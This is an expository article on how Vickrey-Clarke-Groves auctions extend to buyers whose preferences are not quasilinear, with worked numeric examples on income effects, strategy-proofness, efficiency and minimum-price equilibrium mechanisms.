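# Generalised Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms for auctions of several objects when buyers' preferences are not quasilinear

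## How the VCG auction works and why it assumes that payments do not change values

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction sells several objects at once when buyers know what the objects are worth to them but the seller does not. William Vickrey described it for a single object and for identical units in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves reached the same idea for public projects in the early 1970s. In a VCG auction, buyers can do no better than report their values honestly, and the objects go where their total value is highest. Both properties depend on the assumption that each object has a fixed value to each buyer and that the buyer's gain is that value minus the payment. Economists call such preferences *quasilinear*. A telecom company that must borrow heavily to pay for a radio licence does not have quasilinear preferences, and some auction theorists study what should replace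 the VCG auction for such buyers.

In this literature an auction is a *mechanism*, a rule that takes a report of preferences from every buyer and returns an assignment of objects and a payment for each buyer. A *preference profile* is a list of reports, one per buyer. The mechanism's *domain* is the set of preferences it must handle. An ascending auction also fits this definition, although the definition does not mention bidding rounds, because it can be described by the final outcome that each profile leads to.

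### The VCG formula

Write vᵢ(x) for the value that buyer i reports for a set of objects x. The mechanism picks the assignment with the highest total reported value. Buyer i then pays

pᵢ = αᵢ − (the total value that the other buyers get from the chosen assignment),

where αᵢ is the highest total value that the others could have reached with buyer i absent. The payment is thus the loss that buyer i's presence causes the rest. With one object it equals the second-highest value.

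Take two objects, A and B, and three quasilinear buyers who can each use only one of them.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Price of A to this buyer | Price of B to this buyer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 4 | gets A, pays 6 |
| Buyer 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 4 | gets B, pays 4 |
| Buyer 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 | gets nothing, pays 0 |

The best assignment gives A to buyer 1 and B to buyer 2, for a total value of 16. Without buyer 1, the others could get 12 (A to buyer 2, B to buyer 3). With buyer 1 present, they get 6, so buyer 1 pays 12 − 6 = 6. Without buyer 2, the others could get 14. With buyer 2 present, they get 10, so buyer 2 pays 14 − 10 = 4.

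The two price columns come from the same formula. If buyer 1 took B, the others would have only A, worth at most 8 to them, and the charge would be 12 − 8 = 4. Each buyer therefore chooses, in effect, from a menu of prices that depends only on the other buyers' reports. A quasilinear buyer does best by choosing the object with the largest value minus price. Buyer 1 compares 10 − 6 = 4 with 7 − 4 = 3 and prefers A, which the mechanism assigns. This holds in general because value minus menu price equals buyer i's own value plus the highest total value the others can get from the remaining objects, minus αᵢ. Since buyer i cannot influence αᵢ, the outcome that maximises total value is also the best one for buyer i, and a false report can only make the mechanism maximise the wrong total. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, use this argument to prove the general case,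 with any packages and any values, in a few lines.

Quasilinearity also makes the efficient assignment independent of what anyone pays. Adding the buyers' gains (4, 2 and 0) to the seller's revenue (10) cancels the payments and leaves the total value of 16. If buyer 1 held B and buyer 2 held A, swapping would raise buyer 1's value by 3 and lower buyer 2's by 2, so a payment of 2.5 from buyer 1 to buyer 2 would leave both better off. This is true whether they had paid nothing or 100 for their objects. The seller can therefore decide who should get each object before calculating any prices.

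The VCG auction can raise no revenue even when every buyer is quasilinear and nobody has to borrow. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, one bidder is willing to pay $2 billion for a pair of licences but nothing for just one, while two others are each willing to pay $2 billion for a single licence. The two who want single licences win, and each pays zero because neither one's presence reduces the total value that the other bidders get. Ausubel and Milgrom think this revenue problem is decisive against the VCG auction in most practical applications.

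### What a seller may require of a mechanism

A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no buyer can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Buyers then have no reason to spend money finding out what their rivals will do.

An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no other allocation makes someone better off without making anyone worse off, counting the seller, whose welfare is measured by revenue. Malik and Mishra (2020) point out in *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions* that if the seller were left out, any outcome could be improved by giving the buyers money. The other allocations considered may include negative payments even if the mechanism never makes any, because a winner might sell its objects to a rival after the auction.

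*Individual rationality* requires that no buyer end up worse off than if they had received no object and paid nothing; otherwise, buyers might stay away. *No subsidy* rules out negative payments, and the weaker *no subsidy for losers* rules them out only for buyers who win nothing. These two conditions deter fake bidders, who have no interest in the objects and would take part only to collect money. Malik and Mishra concede that *no subsidy* is debatable, and defend it partly by noting that most auction formats in use satisfy it.

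*No wastage* requires the mechanism to give every object to some buyer, so the seller cannot use a reserve price to withhold one. *Strategy-proof multi-object mechanism design* (Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, 2017) argues that governments often cannot keep to a reserve price. For example, India's 2016 spectrum auction left many blocks unsold, and the plan was to auction all of them again. However, *A general characterization of the minimum price Walrasian rule with reserve prices* (Wakabayashi, Sakai and Serizawa, 2025) stresses that reserve prices protect revenue and limit what buyers can gain from collusion, especially when a strong competitor has deterred small bidders. No wastage is more suitable when there are more bidders than objects than when there are too few bidders.

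*Equal treatment of equals* requires that two buyers who report the same preference get outcomes that they find equally good. It is a weak notion of fairness because it does not restrict how the mechanism treats buyers whose preferences differ even slightly, but it has legal weight. *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* (Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, 2026) refers to lawsuits in the United States against auctioneers whose designs discriminated among bidders. Inefficiency seldom leads to lawsuits, and an outsider who does not know the buyers' preferences cannot detect it.

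*Unit demand* means that each buyer can use, or may receive, at most one object. This limit can come from the buyers' preferences, as with most people looking for a house, or the seller can impose it, as the British government did in its 2000 auction of licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks.

A mechanism is *undominated* within a stated class if no other mechanism in that class is at least as good for everyone at every preference profile and better for someone at some profile. Whether a mechanism is undominated can depend on the class and on whether "everyone" includes the seller, so any such claim should specify both.

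These conditions are harder to meet on a larger domain, because a strategy-proof mechanism must remove the gain from more possible lies. Enlarging the domain can therefore reduce the number of acceptable mechanisms from several to one, or from one to none.

### Why quasilinear buyers leave only VCG

For quasilinear buyers the survivor is known. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, studied public decisions in general, of which assigning objects is a special case. A *Groves rule* chooses the decision with the highest total reported value and charges buyer i

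hᵢ(reports of the others) − (the others' total value from the decision),

where hᵢ can be any function at all, so long as buyer i's own report does not enter it. VCG is the Groves rule with hᵢ = αᵢ. Groves rules are strategy-proof by the argument above, since a term outside the buyer's control cannot affect what the buyer wants to report. Holmström proved the converse: if the domain is smoothly connected, every efficient and strategy-proof rule is a Groves rule. Smoothly connected means that a path of admissible valuations joins any two valuations in the domain, with values changing differentiably and at a bounded rate along it. Convex domains qualify, because the straight mixture of two valuations provides the path, and the quasilinear preferences of an auction form a convex domain.

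The proof, in outline, fixes the other buyers' reports and takes buyer i's true valuation to be some point on such a path. Suppose the payment contained an extra term that varied with buyer i's report. Total value is highest at the truthful report because the mechanism is efficient, and total value plus the extra term is also highest there because the mechanism is strategy-proof. Both therefore have zero slope at the truthful report, so the extra term does too. The same argument applies at every point on the path, so the extra term is constant along it.

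Smoothness matters because, with a kink in the valuations, total value can peak so sharply that a small extra reward for a higher report does not shift the peak. Holmström used this to build a counterexample. Gaps in the domain have a similar effect. If values can only be whole numbers and a buyer wins one object by reporting 5 or more, prices of 4.5 and 5 both deter a buyer with value 4 from reporting 5, and both leave a buyer with value 5 willing to report truthfully.

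Two of the seller's conditions then determine hᵢ. Any Groves payment is the VCG payment plus an amount kᵢ that depends only on the others' reports. A buyer who wins nothing has a VCG payment of zero and so pays kᵢ. Individual rationality means that kᵢ cannot be positive, because the loser would have done better by not taking part, and no subsidy for losers means that it cannot be negative. So kᵢ is zero when buyer i loses, and since it does not depend on buyer i's report, it is also zero when buyer i wins. This step requires that buyer i would lose with some report, which Ausubel and Milgrom ensure in their version of the theorem by allowing for a buyer who values everything at zero.

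Holmström regarded the result as negative because Groves payments need not sum to zero, and a community deciding on a bridge may have nowhere to put the surplus. In an auction, the seller can keep it. Morimoto and Serizawa (2015), in *Strategy-proofness and efficiency with non-quasi-linear preferences*, identify a more serious limitation for auctions, which is that the theorem determines only the payments. It relies on quasilinearity to fix the assignment, so without quasilinearity the assignment is open too.

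### Why large payments break the assumption

Quasilinearity is a good approximation when payments are small relative to a buyer's means, a point that economists trace to Alfred Marshall. In spectrum auctions, however, payments are large. The British 3G auction raised £22.5 billion for five licences, about 2.5% of the country's GDP that year, according to Wakabayashi and colleagues. Morimoto and Serizawa write that prices in auctions of spectrum and vehicle ownership licences often equal or exceed bidders' annual revenues.

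Payments on that scale can change what a licence is worth in two ways. First, a mobile operator has to build a network before the licence earns anything, and paying the government leaves less money for masts. Saitoh and Serizawa, in *Vickrey Allocation Rule with Income Effect*, describe the extreme case, in which prices are so high that they damage a company's ability to operate. Second, the bidder may have to borrow, and lenders usually charge more as the loan grows, so the last million of a bid costs the bidder more than the first. Borrowing breaks the quasilinear assumption only when the cost of each extra pound changes with the amount. If every pound paid cost the buyer £1.25, the buyer would behave like a quasilinear one with a proportionally lower value.

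### Classical preferences and a buyer who borrows

The wider class that replaces quasilinear preferences is called *classical* preferences. A buyer with a classical preference ranks pairs of an object and a payment, and the ranking has four properties. The buyer prefers paying less for the same object, and prefers having an object to having none at the same payment. The ranking is continuous, so a tiny change in payment never causes a jump. Any change of object can be offset by some finite amount of money. Papers on packages adapt the second property. Kazumura and Serizawa (2016), in *Efficiency and strategy-proofness in object assignment problems with multi-demand preferences*, require only that each single object be better than none, whereas Malik and Mishra require a larger package to be at least as good as a smaller one inside it.

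A buyer with a classical preference may have no single value for an object, because *willingness to pay* can depend on what the buyer has already paid. At payment t, willingness to pay is the extra amount x that makes the buyer indifferent between having the object at t + x and having nothing at t. *Willingness to sell* is the smallest compensation for which a buyer who has won and paid would give the object up. For a quasilinear buyer, both amounts always equal the value.

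Suppose a buyer would get a benefit of 10 from an object, has 4 in cash and can borrow more at 25% interest. A payment of t costs this buyer t if t is at most 4, and 4 + 1.25(t − 4) = 1.25t − 1 if t is more than 4.

- At zero payment, willingness to pay solves 1.25x − 1 = 10, so it is 8.8. The buyer would use the 4 in cash and borrow 4.8, which costs 6 to repay.
- After the buyer has paid 4 and received nothing, the cash is gone. Each further unit costs 1.25, and willingness to pay is 10/1.25 = 8.
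- After buying at 5, the buyer has borne a cost of 5.25 and is 4.75 better off than at the start. To give up the object and stay as well off, the buyer needs the 5 back, which also cancels the loan, and 4.75 on top. Willingness to sell is 9.75.

The same object, with the same benefit, thus gives three different figures for willingness to pay. Between the first two, willingness to pay falls by 0.2 for each unit already paid. This is a *positive income effect*, which means that willingness to pay rises or stays the same as the buyer has more money left. Economists call such an object a normal good. The models contain no variable for income, but Shinozaki, Kazumura and Serizawa (2025) explain in *Efficient and strategy-proof multi-unit object allocation problems with money* that one can read a payment of zero as the buyer's initial income and a lower payment as a higher income.

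The same industry offers a plausible example of negative income effects, where willingness to pay falls as the buyer gets richer. Low-frequency signals travel further, so an operator with a low-frequency licence needs fewer base stations. That makes the licence most attractive to operators short of cash, and Shinozaki and colleagues give it as an example of an inferior good. Quasilinear preferences are the borderline case, with no income effect.

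The sign of the income effect determines how a winner's willingness to sell compares with its willingness to pay. A winner who paid no more than its willingness to pay at zero payment is at least as well off as at the start, just as if it had no object but had received a gift of money. Its willingness to sell equals what it would be willing to pay for the object after receiving that gift, which is 4.75 for the borrower. With positive income effects, this is at least its original willingness to pay, and the borrower's willingness to sell of 9.75 does exceed its original 8.8. With negative income effects, the winner might sell the object for less than it would have paid to get it.

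Suppose the borrower competes with a quasilinear rival who values the object at 9. If the borrower has bought the object at 5, no trade can make both better off, because the borrower would sell for no less than 9.75 and the rival will pay at most 9. The same is true if the rival has the object and the borrower has paid nothing, because the rival would sell for no less than 9 and the borrower will pay at most 8.8. Both assignments are efficient given their payments, so who should have the object depends on what the buyers have paid.

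The rule for choosing from a menu also fails. Let the object above be A, and add an object B that would bring the borrower a benefit of 6, so that willingness to pay at zero payment is 8.8 for A and 5.6 for B. Suppose A costs 4.4 and B costs 1. Subtracting price from willingness to pay gives 4.4 for A and 4.6 for B, so the rule selects B. But the borrower would be better off with A, which costs 4.5 including interest and leaves a gain of 5.5, against a gain of 5 from B. The rule goes wrong because the 8.8 was calculated with interest on a loan of 4.8, while the borrower needs to borrow only 0.4 to buy A at this price. The generalised VCG mechanism has the same error because it applies the VCG formula to willingness to pay at zero payment. The minimum-price equilibrium mechanism instead charges the lowest market-clearing prices and gives each buyer an object that the buyer wants at those prices.

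## One object, or identical objects with one per buyer

With only one kind of object and at most one per buyer, the generalised VCG mechanism keeps all the properties that VCG has with quasilinear buyers, because a buyer either wins at a single price or loses. The mechanism fails when a buyer has to choose between different objects at different prices.

### The formula and its reference payment

Because willingness to pay can change with what a buyer has already paid, the mechanism needs a fixed payment at which to measure it. Malik and Mishra write this reference payment as t_L. Let wᵢ(A, t_L) be buyer i's willingness to pay for a set of objects A at payment t_L. The mechanism chooses the assignment with the highest total willingness to pay at t_L. It then charges buyer i

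pᵢ = t_L + (the highest total that the others could reach without buyer i) − (the others' total in the chosen assignment),

where both totals add up willingness to pay at t_L. A buyer who wins nothing causes the others no loss and pays t_L, so the L stands for "loser". The standard version sets t_L = 0, and "the generalised VCG mechanism" without further detail means that version.

With one object, the buyer with the highest willingness to pay wins and pays t_L plus the second-highest willingness to pay. When t_L = 0, this is a second-price auction with willingness to pay at zero payment in place of value.

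The reference payment can change the winner. The borrower from the previous section has a willingness to pay of 8.8 at zero payment and 8 at a payment of 4. Suppose the only rival is a quasilinear buyer with a value of 8.5. If t_L = 0, the borrower wins and pays 8.5. If t_L = 4, the rival wins and pays 4 + 8 = 12, while the borrower pays 4 and gets nothing. With two quasilinear buyers, a higher t_L would only add the same amount to both payments.

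Suppose there are m identical objects and more than m buyers, each of whom can have at most one. The m buyers with the highest willingness to pay win. If one of them were absent, the buyer ranked m + 1 would get that winner's object and nobody else's assignment would change, so each winner causes a loss equal to the (m+1)-th highest willingness to pay. When t_L = 0, each winner pays this amount. For example, if there are two objects and the buyers are willing to pay 10, 8.8, 7 and 3, the first two win and each pays 7.

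### Why the mechanism is strategy-proof and efficient

No buyer can gain by lying. Given the other buyers' reports, buyer i can either lose and pay t_L or win and pay t_L + c, where c is the m-th highest willingness to pay among the others. Buyer i's report affects neither amount. By the definition of willingness to pay, buyer i is indifferent between losing at t_L and winning at t_L + wᵢ(t_L), where wᵢ(t_L) is buyer i's willingness to pay for one object. Since buyers prefer to pay less, buyer i wants to win if c is below wᵢ(t_L) and to lose if c is above it. Reporting truthfully gives buyer i the preferred outcome in both cases. If c equals wᵢ(t_L), buyer i is indifferent between winning and losing.

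The proof compares only one pair of outcomes for each buyer, and that comparison depends only on the buyer's willingness to pay at t_L. Willingness to pay at other payments does not matter, so neither does the sign of the income effect.

For efficiency, set t_L = 0 and let p be the price that winners pay. Suppose that some other allocation leaves no buyer worse off. There is a limit to what the seller can collect under it:

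- A buyer who won before and still has an object pays at most p, or would be worse off than before.
- A buyer who lost before and now has an object was getting nothing for free, and so pays at most their own willingness to pay. This is no more than p, because the buyer lost.
- A buyer who has no object in the new allocation pays at most zero. For an earlier loser this is immediate. An earlier winner was at least as well off as with nothing for free, and would be worse off with nothing and a positive payment.

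There are only m objects, so the seller collects at most mp, which is what the mechanism already raises. If any buyer is strictly better off, that buyer pays strictly less than the relevant limit and the seller loses revenue. So no other allocation can improve on the mechanism's outcome. Malik and Mishra give this argument for one object, and it extends to m identical objects with only the number of objects changed.

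Negative income effects do no harm here, even though they can make a winner willing to sell for less than it was originally willing to pay. A winner always wants at least the price back, and no loser will pay more than the price, so they do not trade. In one of Malik and Mishra's examples, a buyer's willingness to pay is 2 + 3t after a payment of t, so it rises as the buyer gets poorer. Suppose this buyer wins the only object at a price of 1.9. Having nothing after paying t is as good for the buyer as having the object after paying 2 + 4t, which equals 1.9 when t is −0.025. Winning is therefore as good as having no object and receiving 0.025, so the buyer would sell for 1.9 + 0.025 = 1.925. A quasilinear buyer with a value of 2 would sell for no less than 2. The best offer from a loser is 1.9, so there is no trade in either case.

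Both proofs also work at other reference payments, and even if each buyer pays a different fixed entry fee, win or lose. Morimoto and Serizawa use such fees to show that strategy-proofness and efficiency alone do not determine payments. As with quasilinear buyers, individual rationality and no subsidy for losers together require the fee to be zero.

The result depends on the requirement, part of the definition of classical preferences, that some finite amount of money can offset any change of object. The borrower satisfies this requirement because more money is always available at 25% interest, but a buyer who cannot exceed a fixed budget on any terms does not. Wakabayashi, Sakai and Shinozaki (2025), in *Strategy-proof rules in object allocation problems with hard budget constraints*, cite a 2012 proof by Dobzinski and colleagues that no mechanism without subsidies is efficient, strategy-proof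 and individually rational when buyers have private budgets of this kind. They show that the conflict remains when there are also income effects.

The second-price auction can fail to be strategy-proof when buyers have budgets. Suppose two buyers each have a budget of 4 and would pay more than 4 for the object if they could. If the auction caps willingness to pay at the budget, they tie, and one of them wins at a price of 4. The other would strictly prefer to have won at that price, and could have done so by reporting a budget of 5. With classical preferences, a tie gives the loser no reason to misreport, because the loser is indifferent between winning at the price and losing. Wakabayashi and colleagues keep strategy-proofness by letting the seller withhold the object in some cases, with reserve prices that depend on the buyers' reports.

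### Why no other mechanism meets the conditions

Efficiency does not require the buyer with the highest willingness to pay at zero payment to win. In the previous section, it was efficient for the borrower (8.8) to keep an object bought at 5 although a rival valued it at 9. So one might expect other mechanisms to be efficient and strategy-proof too, perhaps ones that favour buyers with large income effects.

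In *Vickrey Allocation Rule with Income Effect* (2008), Saitoh and Serizawa considered identical objects with at most one per buyer, on domains that include non-quasilinear preferences. They proved that the generalised VCG mechanism is the only mechanism that is Pareto efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational and never makes a payment negative. Morimoto and Serizawa restate the result with the explicit conditions that there are more buyers than objects and that the domain consists of the classical preferences for which all the objects are interchangeable at equal payments.

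Sakai's *Second price auctions on general preference domains* (2008) obtained a similar result for second-price auctions based on the most a buyer is willing to pay. According to *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (Kurashita and Sakai, 2026), Sakai also showed that envy-freeness can replace efficiency as a condition. An outcome is envy-free if no buyer would rather have another buyer's object and payment. Later papers, including Sakai's *An equity characterization of second price auctions* (2013) and work by Ashlagi and Serizawa, use other fairness conditions in place of efficiency.

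For a single object, the conditions can be somewhat weaker. Shinozaki (2023), in *Efficiency and strategy-proofness in object allocation problems with payments*, states the theorem for any domain that contains all the quasilinear preferences, and requires only that losers receive no subsidy, rather than that no buyer does. A short argument shows why only one mechanism meets the conditions in this case.

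1. A loser pays exactly zero. Individual rationality rules out more and no subsidy for losers rules out less.
2. Each buyer faces a fixed price. Given the others' reports, buyer i must pay the same amount, cᵢ, with every report that wins, or buyer i would always use the cheapest one. As losing is free, buyer i must win if willing to pay more than cᵢ and lose if willing to pay less.
3. The winner has the highest willingness to pay at zero payment. Efficiency requires that somebody gets the object, since giving it away free would be better than keeping it. Suppose that buyer i gets it although buyer j is willing to pay more. Replace buyer i with a quasilinear buyer whose value is above cᵢ but below what j would pay. The replacement also wins at cᵢ, and could then sell the object to j with a gain for both, so the outcome is not efficient.
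4. The price cᵢ is the highest willingness to pay among the other buyers. If cᵢ were lower, a quasilinear buyer with a value between the two amounts would win without having the highest willingness to pay. If cᵢ were higher, a quasilinear buyer with a value between them would lose despite having the highest. Step 3 excludes both.

The third step shows that the mechanism must refuse the borrower, even though selling to the borrower would be efficient. If a strategy-proof mechanism sold the object to the borrower at 5 when a rival valued it at 9, it would also have to sell at 5 to a quasilinear buyer with a value of 6 in the borrower's place, because it cannot offer a price to one and withhold it from the other. That second sale would be inefficient, since the buyer and the rival could both gain from a resale. The argument holds even if nobody in the auction is quasilinear, as long as the mechanism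 must also work for quasilinear buyers.

The first step relies on there being more buyers than objects. If there were an object for every buyer, nobody would ever lose, so a condition on losers' payments would not restrict anything.

### Entry fees that depend on other buyers' reports

The wider family of Groves rules is harder to extend to preferences that are not quasilinear. When preferences are quasilinear, a Groves rule may add to each buyer's VCG payment any amount that depends only on the other buyers' reports. In an auction of one object, this amount works as an entry fee.

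Morimoto and Serizawa show with two buyers and one object that such fees can destroy strategy-proofness when there are income effects. Buyer 1 pays no entry fee, and buyer 2's fee equals the willingness to pay that buyer 1 reports. Buyer 2 would pay up to 2 more for the object after a fee of 4, but only up to 1 more after a fee of 7. Buyer 1's true willingness to pay is 4.

| | Buyer 1 reports 4 (the truth) | Buyer 1 reports 7 |
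|---|---|---|
| Buyer 2's entry fee | 4 | 7 |
| Buyer 2's willingness to pay after the fee | 2 | 1 |
| Winner | Buyer 1 | Buyer 1 |
| Buyer 1 pays | 2 | 1 |

Buyer 1 saves 1 by exaggerating. The fee satisfies the rule for Groves payments because it does not depend on buyer 2's own report. If buyer 2 were quasilinear, the fee would do no harm, because buyer 2 would be willing to pay 2 after any fee and buyer 1 would pay 2 with either report. Here a higher fee leaves buyer 2 with less money and so lowers the amount buyer 2 is willing to pay. Buyer 1's report therefore affects buyer 1's price, but only through buyer 2's income.

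A fixed fee avoids this problem because no report can change it. Morimoto and Serizawa found no efficient and strategy-proof mechanism outside the family with fixed entry fees, but they could not prove that none exists. Their model allows different objects as well as a single one.

### Each assignment rule has at most one payment rule

Using fixed fees to raise or lower everyone's payments can change the assignment. In the borrower's case, moving the reference payment from 0 to 4 can change who wins. *Mechanism design without quasilinearity* (Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, 2020) proves more generally that, on a sufficiently rich domain, at most one payment rule makes a given assignment rule strategy-proof. For quasilinear buyers, the corresponding theorem, revenue equivalence, determines payments only up to a constant.

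The reason is easiest to see with one buyer and one object. Suppose losing costs 0 and winning costs 5 on one price list, while losing costs 1 and winning costs 6 on another. A quasilinear buyer with a value above 5 takes the object under both lists, and one with a value below 5 takes it under neither. But a buyer with income effects might pay up to 5.1 extra to win when losing costs 0, and only up to 4.9 extra when losing costs 1. This buyer takes the object under the first list and declines it under the second, so the two lists cannot both implement the same assignment rule. The income effect could be much smaller than 0.2, since one can always choose a buyer closer to indifference.

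The general proof covers any finite set of alternatives, such as different objects or packages. Strategy-proofness means that, given the other buyers' reports, each alternative has a fixed price. Suppose two different price lists have the same assignment rule. Kazumura and colleagues first show that one list must be higher than the other for every alternative. They then construct a preference that makes some alternative the best choice under one list and the worst under the other. A strategy-proof mechanism must give the buyer this alternative under the first list and a different one under the second, so the two lists cannot have the same assignment rule.

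The domain has to contain the preferences that this construction uses. Think of a preference as a collection of indifference curves, where each curve gives one payment for every alternative such that the buyer is indifferent among them all. For a quasilinear buyer, any two curves are parallel. The condition, which Kazumura and colleagues call two-point richness, applies to pairs of curves that

- lie one above the other,
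- depart from being parallel by less than some fixed amount Δ > 0, in the direction of a positive income effect, and
- respect any ranking of the alternatives that all buyers share, such as that an object is better than none.

For every such pair, the domain must contain some preference that has both curves. The set of all classical preferences meets this condition, as does the set of all preferences with positive income effects. So does any domain that includes all the preferences with positive income effects within a small distance of the quasilinear ones. The quasilinear domain does not, because the curves of a quasilinear preference are parallel. So once the mechanism must also handle arbitrarily small positive income effects, it can no longer add a constant to everyone's payment.

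On a rich domain, the generalised VCG mechanism's assignment rule determines its payments. If the object goes to the buyer with the highest willingness to pay at zero payment, only second-price payments make the mechanism strategy-proof. With quasilinear buyers, this conclusion also requires individual rationality and no subsidy for losers.

Income effects also make it harder for a seller to stop paying subsidies to losers. The seller can raise all prices by the amount of the subsidy without changing the choices of quasilinear buyers, but some buyers with income effects would choose differently. Kazumura and colleagues show that a seller facing one buyer can still replace any strategy-proof and individually rational mechanism with one that charges zero for the outside option and collects at least as much, whatever the buyer's preference. The new mechanism may have to give the buyer a more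 expensive alternative than before.

### Buyers who care who else wins

The results above assume that a loser does not care who won. This is doubtful in a spectrum auction, because the winners go on to compete with the losers. Shinozaki notes that a company may benefit if another firm in its group wins a licence and suffer if a hostile firm does. To allow for this, Shinozaki lets each buyer rank combinations of who ends up with the object (which may be the seller) and what the buyer pays. At any given payment, each buyer prefers winning to any other outcome.

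The reference point is again a problem, because willingness to pay must now be measured from a particular outcome for the object as well as a particular payment. For each buyer, Shinozaki's *generalised pivotal rule* measures it from a payment of zero and the winner who would be worst for that buyer. The rule then applies the VCG formula to the resulting amounts. If no buyer cares who else wins, it is the same as the generalised VCG mechanism.

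Shinozaki proves that the rule is efficient and strategy-proof, and gives losers no subsidy, if two conditions hold. Every buyer must be *identity-independent*, which means indifferent at zero payment about which of the other buyers wins. All buyers except at most one must also have *positive externalities*, which means they like another buyer winning at least as much as the seller keeping the object. The rule also satisfies a weak form of individual rationality: every buyer does at least as well as under the worst possible outcome at zero payment. The ordinary form would be stricter here, because a buyer who stays away cannot prevent a rival from winning. On any domain that meets the two conditions and contains all quasilinear preferences without externalities, no other mechanism has these four properties.

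Under the two conditions, the seller never keeps the object and a loser does not mind which rival gets it, so each buyer again faces only two outcomes, winning or losing to a rival. The rule becomes a second-price auction in which each buyer's bid is the most they would pay to win rather than have a rival win.

If all buyers may have non-quasilinear preferences, no mechanism has the four properties once either condition is relaxed. The problem starts with the number of prices each buyer faces. Suppose two buyers would each pay 10 to win instead of seeing the other win, and 6 to have the seller keep the object instead. Keeping it is worth 12 in total and selling it only 10, so the efficient outcome is not to sell. The VCG formula gives each buyer three prices: 10 if the buyer wins, 4 if the seller keeps the object, and 0 if the rival wins. Willingness to pay measured from one reference point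 is enough to choose between two alternatives, but with income effects it may not identify the best of three.

Identity-dependent preferences cause the same problem, because a buyer then faces a separate price for each possible winner. Shinozaki finds two cases in which a mechanism still exists. In the first, the buyers who care which rival wins are all quasilinear and have positive externalities, while the remaining buyers meet the original two conditions. The generalised pivotal rule is then still the only mechanism with the four properties. In the second, a single buyer may have income effects and care which rival wins, while everyone else is quasilinear and identity-independent and has positive externalities. Here Shinozaki changes the rule so that the single buyer chooses directly from the menu of prices, and any other buyer who wins as a result pays for the largest loss that this causes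 the rest.

Shinozaki illustrates the menu with four quasilinear buyers, for whom the changed rule and ordinary VCG give the same outcome. Buyer 1 values winning at 12, and values a win by buyer 2, 3 or 4 at 8, 4 or 3. Buyers 2, 3 and 4 value winning at 3, 10 and 6, and care about no other outcome, except that in some cases they dislike the seller keeping the object. Buyer 1 can pay 10 to win, 7 to have buyer 2 win, nothing to have buyer 3 win, or 4 to have buyer 4 win. Buyer 1 does best by letting buyer 3 win, which gives buyer 1 a gain of 4, compared with 2 from winning. Buyer 3 then pays 8, because without buyer 3 the object would have gone to buyer 1, who values winning at 12 and buyer 3's win at only 4. If buyer 1 had income effects, subtracting prices from values could give the wrong answer, but buyer 1 could still pick the best item from the menu. The rule can handle only one buyer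 with income effects, because the menu prices are calculated from the other buyers' values, which must not depend on what those buyers pay.

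## Different objects with one per buyer

When the objects differ, the generalised VCG mechanism is no longer strategy-proof or efficient, even if only one buyer has income effects. The minimum-price equilibrium mechanism has both properties.

### How the generalised VCG mechanism fails

Three buyers compete for objects A and B. Buyer 2 is quasilinear and values A at 1 and B at 8. Buyer 3 is quasilinear and values A at 4 and B at 1. Buyer 1 has income effects and finds the three outcomes in each row of this table equally good:

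| Having nothing and | Having A and | Having B and |
|---|---|---|
| paying 0 | paying 10 | paying 13 |
| receiving 6 | paying 4 | paying 9 |
| receiving 7 | paying 3 | paying 8 |

Buyer 1 would pay 10 for A in every row. Buyer 1 would pay 13 for B at zero payment but 15 after receiving 6 or 7, which is a positive income effect. So buyer 1 values B at 3 more than A in the top row and 5 more in the other two.

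The generalised VCG mechanism uses only the top row. Giving A to buyer 1 and B to buyer 2 yields a total willingness to pay of 10 + 8 = 18, while giving B to buyer 1 and A to buyer 3 yields 13 + 4 = 17, so the mechanism chooses the first allocation. Without buyer 1, the others' total would be 12 instead of 8, so buyer 1 pays 4 for A. Without buyer 2, the others' total would be 17 instead of 10, so buyer 2 pays 7 for B.

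Buyer 1 would rather have B. Under the VCG formula, buyer 1's price for B would be 12 − 4 = 8, which is as good for buyer 1 as getting A at 3. If buyer 1 reports a willingness to pay of 15 for B instead of 13, the total for the other assignment rises to 19 and buyer 1 gets B at 8. Buyer 1 gains as much from this misreport as from a discount of 1 on A.

The truthful outcome is also inefficient. Suppose buyer 1 takes B and pays 9, buyer 3 takes A and pays 4, and buyer 2 receives 1 for giving up B. All three buyers are as well off as before, and the seller collects 9 + 4 − 1 = 12 instead of 11.

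Morimoto and Serizawa use a similar example to show that the mechanism has neither property. Zhou and Serizawa (2023), in *Multi-object auction design beyond quasi-linearity*, show that the loss of efficiency can be arbitrarily large. In their example, three buyers who have paid nothing so far are willing to pay (1, 2), (20, 10) and (10, 30) for A and B. The mechanism sells A to buyer 2 for 1 and B to buyer 3 for 2. But buyer 2 would be just as happy with B for free, and buyer 3 with A for 8. Swapping the objects at these prices would raise revenue from 3 to 8 and leave every buyer as well off as before. Multiplying every amount in the example by a thousand would also multiply the loss by a thousand. The mechanism therefore cannot guarantee even approximate efficiency on the domain of all classical preferences. Zhou and Serizawa prove that it cannot guarantee approximate strategy-proofness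 there either.

### Market-clearing prices

The alternative starts from a list of prices, one for each object. At these prices, a buyer *demands* an option (an object at its price, or nothing for free) if the buyer likes no other option more. A buyer who likes several options equally may demand all of them. The prices *clear the market* if the seller can give every buyer an option that the buyer demands, and every object left over has a price of zero. Economists call the prices and this assignment of objects a Walrasian equilibrium.

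Every such outcome is efficient, for much the same reason as with identical objects. In any other allocation that left no buyer worse off, each buyer would pay at most the market price for what they get, and any buyer who was better off would pay less. The seller already collects the sum of all the market prices, because unsold objects have a price of zero, so making any buyer better off in this way would reduce the seller's revenue.

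Alkan and Gale showed in 1990 that market-clearing prices always exist when buyers have classical preferences and can each have at most one object. There may be many such price lists. Demange and Gale (1985), in *The Strategy Structure of Two Sided Matching Markets*, studied a more general market in which partners, such as firms and workers, pair up and pay each other. Their results imply that the market-clearing price lists form a lattice. If two lists clear the market, so does the list that takes the lower of the two prices for each object. One list therefore has the lowest market-clearing price for every object, and the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism charges those prices. More than one assignment may be possible at these prices, but every buyer is indifferent among them.

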